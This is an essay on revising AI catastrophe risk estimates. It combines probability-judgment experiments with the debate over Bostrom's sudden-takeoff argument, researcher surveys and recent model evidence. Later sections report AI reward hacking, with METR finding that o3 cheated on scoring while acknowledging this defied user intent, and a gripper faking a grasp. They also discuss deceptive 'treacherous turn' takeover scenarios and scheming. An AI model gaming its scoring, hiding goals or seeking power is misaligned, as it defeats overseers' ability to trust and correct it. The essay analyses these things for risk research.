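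Miss Marple's method is partly justified because she had seen the culprit. It resembles the response to Voorbraak's undercover agent, whose report cleared Peter but had no bearing on whether the killer was a man. The Princeton students had no similar glimpse of the hidden draw, so they had less reason to keep the total probability for blue objects unchanged.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

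In the murder-mystery experiments, participants could see which suspect had been eliminated. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports a study in which people received a list with entries already missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes this study.

Some students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Every student imagined 100 failures and divided them among the branches shown. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

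Students with the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. For students who couldn't see those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled, to roughly 16%. About four-fifths of the missing 39 points went to the battery, fuel and other engine problems, which were no more likely to stop a car than before.

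This is close to what deletion would produce. If the students had removed the three branches from the full diagram and rescaled the rest, the catch-all would have been 7.8 / 61, or about 13%. The government office that forgot sudden takeover also had to choose whether to delete the route or pass its probability to unlisted routes. If the office's new staff divided the probability as these students did, "unlisted route" would gain about 0.03 of the missing 0.15, and most of the rest would inflate the estimates for gradual loss of control and misuse.

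That calculation holds the total fixed, as the question about 100 failures did. In a further study, Slovic and colleagues asked people how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and those with a shortened diagram gave lower estimates than those with the full one. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to AI risk because it suggests that a shorter list of routes can make the total risk seem lower to readers who have learned nothing about the missing routes.

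Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. Experienced search planners showed a related weakness in an experiment with an invented missing-person case. The 32 men estimated how likely the person was to still be inside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left it rated the person as more likely to be outside than did those who first considered different ways the person could still be inside.

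*Facts vs. Fears* attributes such errors to availability, the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. Russo and Kolzow (1994) also start from the finding that the catch-all gains too little. In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, they propose two more explanations to test alongside availability. One is ambiguity, since a person who can't see an ignition branch might file a faulty spark plug under "other engine problems". The other is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes.

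If a reader can't think of the missing routes to AI catastrophe, asking her to spend a few minutes looking might help. If she instead trusts the people who wrote the list, she may have thought of a takeover and concluded that they had good reasons to omit it. That conclusion would be sensible if they had refuted the route, but not if they had forgotten it.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation that covers both the missing branches and, less completely, the murder suspects. In the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis F rather than its alternative G is

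P(F rather than G) = s(F) / (s(F) + s(G))

The important assumption is that a description usually gains support when somebody unpacks it into its parts. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although these are the same event. They may take the mention of specific causes as a hint that those causes are likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to take their own digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

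In the fault-tree study, removing three branches packed them into "all other problems". If the support for each branch equals the percentage it received in the full diagram, the three remaining branches total 53.2 and the catch-all should have 46.8. Packing must then have cut the catch-all's support to about 10 to produce an estimate of 16% (10 out of 63.2).

The theory can also explain why ratings of murder suspects sum to more than 100%. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, by Brenner and Koehler, describes how a person judging one possibility combines all its rivals into a single residual, which has less support than the rivals would have separately. Suppose four suspects each have a support of 1, but any three of them grouped as "somebody else" have only 1.5. Each suspect's probability is then 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four ratings sum to 160%.

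If one suspect is cleared, "somebody else" now means two people, with a packed support of perhaps 1.25. Each remaining rating rises to 1 / 2.25, or 44%. This is an increase of about a tenth, small enough that a person might easily not bother with it, whereas conditioning would raise each rating by a third. When only two suspects remain, "somebody else" is a single person, so each suspect gets 50%. This fits the finding that people handle two hypotheses better than several. But the theory doesn't fully explain ratings that stay exactly the same, unless the packed support barely depends on who is included.

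Later work has found exceptions to both parts of the theory. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports experiments in which people's probabilities for just two alternatives summed to more or less than 1, though under support theory they should sum to exactly 1. In other experiments, unpacking a category by mentioning unusual examples made people think the whole category less likely. A list of AI catastrophes that opened with its strangest scenario might therefore lower readers' estimates of the total risk, even if every scenario on it was possible.

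### What the experiments imply for AI risk

The murder mysteries and the Princeton experiment suggest two ways people might depart from conditioning when they rule out a route. The next table applies both to the running example.

| Possibility | Before | Conditioning | Routes as separate questions | Total for catastrophe kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden takeover | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gradual loss of control | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.15 | 0.214 |
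| C: deliberate misuse | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| U: unlisted route | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| S: no AI catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the routes | 0.50 | 0.412 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Sum of all entries | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

If she treats the routes as separate questions, ruling out A lowers their sum by the full 0.15, to 0.35. That is about six points too low, because she has not raised B, C and U as conditioning requires. She has not raised S either, so if an interviewer asks her for the chance of no catastrophe, she will still say 0.50, which implies a total risk of 0.50. She could therefore seem to have overreacted or not reacted at all, depending on whether the interviewer adds up her routes or asks about S.

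If "AI goes wrong" is instead a salient category for her, she may keep its total at 0.50 and raise the probability of each remaining route by 43%. The Princeton results suggest that pessimists are more likely to do this, since students kept the total unchanged mainly when they thought the category likely. Suppose a pessimist gives 0.20 to each of four routes and then rules one out. Conditioning lowers his total from 0.80 to 0.75, while keeping the category's total leaves it at 0.80. The results suggest that somebody who thinks catastrophe unlikely is more likely to condition, though that tendency was weaker.

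These applications go well beyond what the researchers tested. In a murder mystery, somebody certainly committed the crime, and in the fault-tree question, the car certainly failed to start. Neither task has an entry like S, so neither can show whether people let the total fall when they rule out a route. In another study, people who saw shortened diagrams gave lower estimates of the total chance of a starting failure, but they were compared with other people who saw different diagrams. The study didn't test how people who believed the ignition was faulty would revise their estimates after learning that it was fine.

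The students also knew that the suspects were mutually exclusive, whereas routes to AI catastrophe can overlap. Van Wallendael and Hastie suggest that people may treat suspects as separate questions because most real problems lack a complete list of exclusive possibilities. If so, the habit is not always a bad one. An AI researcher who leaves her estimate for misuse unchanged after ruling out a takeover may be making the students' mistake. But if she was estimating whether misuse would ever cause a catastrophe, regardless of what happened first, ruling out a takeover need not change her estimate.

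It is harder to say whether AI experts would do better than the students. The students spent less than an hour on a fictional case to fulfil a course requirement, whereas some AI forecasters have spent years on the question and know the rule for conditioning. The mechanics' results suggest that expertise may not be enough. But mechanics learn from hundreds of cars that fail to start, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes, so the problem could be smaller or larger among forecasters than among mechanics.

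A better test would ask forecasters for the probability of each route, of unlisted routes and of no catastrophe, both before and after they accept that one route is closed. It would have to define the routes as mutually exclusive without forcing the answers to sum to 100%, since that would hide the habit of treating routes as separate questions. Asking only for the total risk would not show where forecasters moved the closed route's probability.

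## What happened to risk estimates when the sudden-takeoff argument lost support

Around 2014, the best-known reason to fear AI was that a single system would suddenly become far more capable than people and every rival system. Over the next few years, prominent researchers stopped relying on this argument but kept worrying about AI for other reasons. Some observers saw this as ordinary progress in a young field, while others suspected that the worry had never depended much on the arguments. Hardly any AI safety researchers published risk estimates for each route before and after the change.

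### The argument in *Superintelligence*

The most detailed version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asks how long a machine with human-level general intelligence would take to become radically superintelligent, a transition he calls takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, gives his categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models the speed as a ratio:

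Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts investment, and to grow faster after "crossover", when most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. Recalcitrance may also fall. The project could buy much more hardware, the system could read the whole internet, or developers might find the last missing insight when everything else was ready. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

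After crossover, the growth of intelligence depends on both optimization power and recalcitrance. If optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. The summary expresses doubt that the argument holds and calls its account of the period before crossover the most controversial part. A comment below the summary adds that developers would probably have exploited cheap hardware and internet text on the way to human level, leaving little of that easy progress for later.

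In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's book. He found that three of Bostrom's claims depend on a sudden jump in capability: that one system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a dangerous system would hide its goals.

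A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for complete world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group, participants considered how big that lead would have to be. By one estimate, a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this productivity gain would give the team only a modest share of world output. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

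Another participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others pointed out that the Spanish had local allies and carried diseases to which they were immune. Someone replied that an AI system might also find allies, by advising one side in a war between people.

The other two claims are about learning. If a system goes from human level to superintelligence within days, its developers have no time to discover that its goals are wrong and try again. The system also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower people, and then turn on them, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If progress is gradual, people would probably catch some weaker systems attempting the same deception earlier.

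### Whether the book relies on a jump

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also treats a very rapid takeoff as Bostrom's main support for a decisive strategic advantage. But one defender of the book recalled that it did not rely on a discontinuity, and that Bostrom argued progress would be extremely fast once AI systems could do everything people can, which is compatible with steady progress up to that point. He added that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not depend on a single system winning. His opponent replied that Bostrom gives one chapter to futures with many powerful systems and most of the rest to futures with one.

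They disagreed partly because a "jump" can mean two things. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that progress can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a sudden change in capability or its rate of growth, while fast continuous progress follows a single accelerating trend. In Bostrom's diagram, the rate of growth changes abruptly at human level and again at crossover. In the continuous version, the curve steepens earlier because AI speeds up research a little before it can do all the research itself. Both curves are about equally steep once AI is superhuman, but if the research is equally difficult in both cases, the continuous curve reaches superhuman level sooner.

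Bostrom's claims require different kinds of jumps in AI capability. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. In a two-month takeoff, the leader would be superintelligent before the rival's takeoff began, whereas in a three-year takeoff the rival would follow the same path six months behind and never be hopelessly outmatched. A decisive advantage therefore requires a takeoff that is short compared with the gap between competitors, but progress can still be continuous. The treacherous turn depends more on what happens before AI reaches human level, since people are most likely to be fooled if they have never seen a weaker system try to deceive them.

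### What later arguments kept and dropped

According to Adamczewski, the book combines a focus on alignment with a sudden jump and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump from the argument but still saw alignment as the source of the risk. They argue that if people deploy misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values may gradually lose influence over the future. Adamczewski notes that the two seemed undecided about whether this would count as an existential risk.

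An AI system must be much more capable than the next-best system to gain a decisive advantage, but for people to lose influence gradually, AI systems in general only have to be more capable than people.

Other researchers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski observes that these dangers do not depend on a sudden takeoff and are rarely existential in scale. A person who moved all her probability of extinction from a sudden takeover to misuse would therefore need an argument that misuse could cause extinction to justify keeping the same total.

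Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who first became interested in AI by reading Bostrom, explained his doubts about the classic AI risk arguments in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the arguments relied on an unstated assumption, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, a term borrowed from Yudkowsky. In it, AI changes the world very little until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a system with roughly the abilities of a human brain. Garfinkel separated this from the question of how quickly such a system would then improve, which Bostrom and others had discussed at length.

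He thought it more plausible that AI systems would take over tasks year by year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, many others would already outperform people at most tasks. Institutions would have had time to adapt, and people would have seen smaller failures. He mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to look as though it was holding an object when it wasn't. If training often produces deception, he argued, people using millions of AI systems should notice it long before any one system could destroy the world.

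Garfinkel also questioned how much instrumental convergence can show. Most possible designs for an aeroplane have at least one window open, but engineers do not build planes that way. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead an AI system to seize power, developers do not choose goals at random. He later clarified that he thought people had drawn stronger conclusions from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence than they support, not that either idea was false.

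Garfinkel told an interviewer that his credence in an existential safety failure had fallen by roughly an order of magnitude. His concern about other ways AI could matter in the long run had risen "a decent amount", but not enough to make up for the fall.

Garfinkel gave no figures, but invented ones show what this implies. Suppose he had put the risk of such a failure at 0.10 and the risk from other routes at 0.05. If the first falls to 0.01 and all other outcomes, including no catastrophe, keep their relative probabilities, the risk from other routes rises only to 0.055. An increase to 0.08 would need its own evidence or arguments, and the total would still fall from 0.15 to 0.09. Garfinkel's answer is about "interest and concern", so it is uncertain whether his credence in the other routes rose or fell, but he clearly did not transfer all of the lost probability to them.

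### What a change of arguments shows

One critic asked why researchers would change their arguments if the old ones were sound. He would have expected refinements, and he accepted that some of the newer work refines the older, but much of it seemed to him to describe a different danger. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar point in an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, saying that the new arguments share little with the old ones except the conclusion that AI is uniquely dangerous. Keeping a conclusion while replacing the reasons for it is suspicious, because people who would have believed the conclusion anyway would do the same.

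Defenders reply that a new argument can identify a danger Bostrom missed without showing that his argument was weak. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* goes further and denies that the basic assumptions changed much. In its account, the classic argument is that growth would become very fast once an AI system exceeded people in every relevant ability. Christiano accepts that growth would be explosive by then, and disagrees mainly about the years before. People became less confident that AI would reach that level through a sudden jump.

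The critic and the defenders disagreed about which new arguments were refinements. One disputed case was "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may pursue goals other than the ones its training rewarded. The critic called this a refinement because it divides the original alignment problem into two levels. A defender called it a separate problem because either level could fail while the other succeeded.

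The field's membership had also changed. Some people outside the AI safety community in 2010 probably already feared misuse more than takeover. If they joined later, the community's arguments would shift without anyone changing their mind. Finding out whether an argument's loss of support changed anyone's estimate therefore requires following individuals, as Garfinkel's interview does for one person.

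### Withdrawn or refuted

Garfinkel compares his position to finding gaps in a published mathematical proof that someone may still repair. This withdraws an argument, as in the earlier flawed-proof example. Someone who had raised her credence in a sudden takeover from 0.05 to 0.15 because of the book would likewise end up with a total of 0.441.

Other parts of the case against a sudden jump are evidence that it won't happen. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares past technologies. Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved through many small inventions. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction can't happen until several breakthroughs have been made. AI attracts enormous effort, so it probably won't resemble early flight. A jump would then require intelligence to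 have a threshold like that of a chain reaction.

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump in AI ability. He expected that when an AI system improved the abilities it uses to improve itself, the process would either fade out or accelerate sharply, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also pointed to the large difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, despite their similar DNA. The historical comparison lowers the probability of a jump but does not settle whether he was right.

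How far the total should fall also depends on how much of a person's estimate came from the possibility of a sudden jump. One reader of Adamczewski's essay suspected that many people who cared about the scenario had always thought it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 50% with a sudden jump and 10% without one, and both cut their probability of a jump to a quarter of its earlier value. The total falls more for the person who started with the higher probability of a jump.

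| | Probability of a jump | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a jump | 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Thought a jump unlikely | 0.2, then 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The first person's total falls by 24 percentage points and the second's by only 6.

These figures keep the risk without a jump at 0.1, but the same debate might change that estimate too. Garfinkel's reasons for expecting early warnings also apply to gradual loss of control, although people may not act on those warnings. Another reader of Adamczewski's essay was less reassured, arguing that people may keep using an early system they know is misaligned because it is useful and hard to fix. A third imagined decades of worsening accidents from which every country drew a different lesson.

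### Whether the replacements were already in the total

In the running example, the person already gives 0.15 to gradual loss of control (B) and 0.10 to unlisted routes (U). If Christiano's account describes what she meant by B, its publication doesn't add a route. She can raise her probability for B if the account is more convincing than she expected, but not just because the argument for A has failed. If gradual loss of control had been new to her, the account would only have split U into that route and the remaining unlisted ones, as the discovery that AI systems could collude did earlier.

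*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists both Bostrom (2014) and Christiano (2021) among people who have favourably discussed the argument that highly capable AI agents with bad goals will come to direct the future. A careful reader of *Superintelligence* could therefore have included some of the later worry in a risk estimate in 2014. Garfinkel probably hadn't included all of it, since he says he became interested in the topic mainly because of the danger of a single agent causing havoc.

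How people found a replacement argument also affects whether it supports the old total, just as it mattered how the institute chose which route to clear. Suppose somebody who puts the total risk at 0.441 hears a persuasive new argument for catastrophe. If clever people looking for such an argument would have found one with probability 0.9 if catastrophe was coming and 0.8 if it wasn't, the total rises only to 0.47. If the second probability is 0.3 instead, the total rises to 0.70. A probability that low requires an argument detailed enough for critics to expose it if it were wrong.

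Garfinkel thought the replacement arguments had not yet had that kind of scrutiny. Some consisted of a few blog posts, and he cited an exchange between Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson as an example. Hanson read Christiano as worrying about principal-agent problems, in which a person hires somebody whose interests differ from hers and whose work she cannot fully check. He objected that economists have not found these problems to be worse with smarter agents. Christiano replied, and the exchange then trailed off. Garfinkel was uneasy that millions of dollars and many careers depended on arguments at this stage, although he still supported the growth of AI safety research.

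### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys might seem to offer a better record than individual recollections. AI Impacts, the research group Grace leads, has repeatedly asked published machine learning researchers to assume that there will at some point be high-level machine intelligence, which roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

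| Survey year | Respondents | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six publication venues | 5% |

The median risk estimate stayed at 5% while the sudden-takeoff argument lost support among AI safety researchers and other expectations changed a great deal. In the 2023 survey, respondents on aggregate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in all tasks by 2047, which The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* also reports. In the 2022 survey, that date was about 13 years later.

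The surveys can't show whether the median stayed stable because the lost argument made no difference or because other routes took up all of its probability. Respondents estimated the total risk, not the risk from each route. Most of them write machine learning papers and may never have based their answer on Bostrom's argument. Each survey also used a new sample, and most of the researchers invited did not reply. Major advances in language models during this period could have raised fears of misuse while fears of a sudden takeover declined.

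The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. In 2022, almost half of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, while a quarter gave it 0%. If everyone who answered 20% had lowered their estimate to 10%, the median would not have changed.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Support theory predicts this pattern when a description mentions a specific cause. A difference of five points between two surveys could therefore come from the wording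 alone.

One question in the surveys was close to the disputed argument. It described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, about half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this argument was broadly right. So the belief that AI safety researchers were disputing may never have lost support among machine learning researchers as a group. But the question did not cover whether a single system would pull ahead, and an acceleration over five years could be continuous.

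The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so a permanent loss of control with billions still alive would not count as extinction.

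These figures can't extend the AI Impacts series because the tournament's questions had a deadline, covered a narrower outcome, and did not assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuasive explanations, yet the two groups' estimates barely converged. This suggests that single arguments seldom move such estimates far, but the organisers did not test this by removing one argument at random and measuring the effect.

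### The partial return of the scenario in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made public statements about recursive self-improvement, and in September researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

A simple model shows when AI improvement would become self-sustaining. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1 / (1 − k) improvements, including the first. That total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the process continues without outside help for as long as k stays at or above 1.

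The value of k can start very low. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their time searching, the company saves only 0.05% of their working time, so its next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. A tool that helped with all of their work would have a much larger effect. Evidence that AI now helps with research is therefore evidence that k has risen, but it doesn't show k is close to 1.

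The model also shows why self-sustaining feedback need not mean a sudden takeover. If k is 1.05 and each round takes a year, improvements come only 5% faster from one year to the next. If each round takes a day, they come more than four times as fast after a month. And if several companies pass the threshold within weeks of one another, none of them may gain a decisive advantage. But k could rise smoothly to 1 and growth could still become self-sustaining there, as a nuclear chain reaction does, so smooth progress so far is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks.

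Fast progress could be dangerous even if no single system took over. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people will have to settle questions such as what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space faster than existing institutions can manage, with no time for "slow trial and error". This extends Bostrom's concern about having no second chance to a whole society, which could make lasting mistakes even if its AI systems were aligned.

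Suppose the person in the running example had dropped Bostrom's argument and returned A to 0.05, leaving her total at 0.441. She now judges that the 2026 evidence is twice as likely if a sudden takeover is coming as under any other possibility. Her credence in A rises to 0.095 and her total to 0.468. If she had already moved A's lost probability to gradual loss of control, she has to decide whether she had a separate reason for doing so. If she didn't, raising A in response to the new evidence would count some of the same risk twice.

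## Scenarios tested against real language models

The dispute over sudden takeoff was about systems that nobody had built. Since 2023, researchers have been able to test some other fears about AI on language models in everyday use. Three of these are that AI will misunderstand what people want, that it will hide its real goals, and that it will help untrained people make biological weapons. There is some evidence against each, but it often rules out less than it first seemed to.

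### An AI that misunderstands its instructions

Yudkowsky once illustrated the danger of AI with a story about a genie. A man whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. Soares used a similar example in a 2017 talk, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

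Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, unlike the genie or the broom, generally does what people mean, even when that differs slightly from what they say. It also gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett separates two problems. The first is specifying human values, which means obtaining a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The second is making an AI system care about that function. In his reading, MIRI's researchers expected both to be hard, and GPT-4 showed that the first is easier than they expected. He therefore wants them to "probably update in the direction of alignment being easier than they thought". He gives no figure and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

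Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was shaping what a superintelligence prefers, and that he had never, since 1996, expected one to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Another reply from MIRI's side compared an AI's understanding of values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help but don't remove the main obstacle. MIRI's Rob Bensinger did not think MIRI had ever considered Barnett's function an important part of the problem. Soares added that the hard part of specifying values is picking out something that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it, rather than answering everyday moral questions. He included even this in a part that he put at less than 20% of the whole alignment problem.

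Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he never made, since his post says that MIRI expected AI to understand human values. As evidence of what they used to think, he cited a 2010 exchange in which somebody remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky called this well said. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that ability for alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language skills so early, and that this changes some of their models of AI.

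This argument about who said what matters for the total risk. Suppose that alignment requires solving both of Barnett's problems and that the two are independent. The next table compares two people who start with the same estimate of the risk of a misaligned AI and then learn that specifying values is certain to succeed.

| Earlier view | Chance of specifying values | Chance of making AI care | Risk before | Risk after |
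|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems are hard | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Almost all the difficulty is in making AI care | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The first person's risk falls by 24 percentage points and the second's by less than one. If MIRI's researchers always held the second person's view, they have little reason to lower their estimate. But people's memories of their past views are unreliable, and one reader of the exchange thought that many in the community had conveniently forgotten what they believed around 2007. People who forget that a fear was part of their estimate won't know to lower the estimate when the fear turns out to be unfounded.

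Even the second person should lower her estimate a little. A commenter who mostly sided with MIRI conceded that GPT-4's common sense must be some evidence that alignment is easier, because people would have been alarmed if it had none. Suppose she put the total risk at 0.50, gave GPT-4 a 0.8 chance of showing common sense, and would have raised her estimate to 0.60 if it had failed. Weighted by probability, her two possible new estimates must average 0.50, so success should lower her estimate to 0.475.

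For anyone who did fear misspecified goals, the evidence bears on more than one route, because in the running example either a sudden takeover (A) or a gradual loss of control (B) could begin with systems that pursue the wrong goal. Suppose GPT-4's behaviour is half as likely if A or B is coming as it is otherwise. The weights of A and B then fall from 0.15 to 0.075 each, and the total risk drops from 0.50 to 0.35 / 0.85, or 0.412. Completely ruling out A gave the same figure, although the evidence here is much weaker.

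Misuse (C) is different, because an AI system that reliably does what its users intend is also more useful to users who want to cause harm. If GPT-4's behaviour is one and a half times as likely under C as under U or S, the total risk is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.444, because the rise in C offsets some of the fall in A and B.

Later evidence has partly supported both sides. A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the content. He described the old fear as a system pursuing a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and observed that language models usually don't do this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need some grasp of concepts like "honesty" very early in training. It adds that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them.

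METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has observed something like this gap. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on programming and AI research tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. After OpenAI's model o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs.

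o3 could say what the user wanted but did something else, which fits MIRI's distinction better than the genie story. But on some tasks it reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intentions, so misunderstanding hasn't entirely disappeared. How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. On a second collection the rate was more than 43 times as high, perhaps because o3 could see exactly how those tasks were scored. On one task in that collection, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Barnett's claim that models "usually" follow people's intentions fits the results from the first collection much better than those from the second.

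None of this settles what a far more capable system would do. One commenter observed that MIRI had always expected the hard problems to begin with systems at or above human level, so its researchers could learn little about those problems from GPT-4. That position is consistent, but it frustrates critics. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objects that they do not offer "a testable theory that can be falsified with data". If good behaviour in today's models is almost no evidence of how more capable systems will behave, MIRI's researchers should also be cautious about treating today's bad behaviour as confirmation of their fears.

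### Counting possible goals

A capable system with goals its developers would reject has a reason to hide them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) call an AI system "scheming" if it plans to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking it is aligned. They argue against what they call a central reason to expect scheming, which Carlsmith set out in the report *Scheming AIs*.

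Carlsmith's argument is that a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training will help it achieve that goal later. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

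Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. They imagine training a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

Networks that do badly on new data can exist. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data but little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a network close to these bad ones that was still right 98.5% of the time on new data. So training strongly favours some outcomes over others, and we can't tell which by counting them.

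Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when a person has no reason to prefer one over another. The answer then depends on how she divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if the options are "it happens" and "it doesn't". They also argue that talk of goals is a way to describe patterns in behaviour, which training shapes directly. They therefore reject the idea that an AI system has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. They conclude that people should assign a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" to scheming emerging spontaneously.

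That conclusion needs more support than a flaw in the counting argument. Suppose someone assigns scheming a probability of 0.30 because of the argument and would otherwise have assigned it 0.10. If she rejects the argument, she should return to 0.10. To go from 0.10 to 0.001, she needs evidence that is about 110 times as likely if AI systems don't scheme as if they do.

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. But Belrose and Pope give these reasons in a few lines and leave the details for a later post, so their 0.1% figure depends on the least developed part of the essay.

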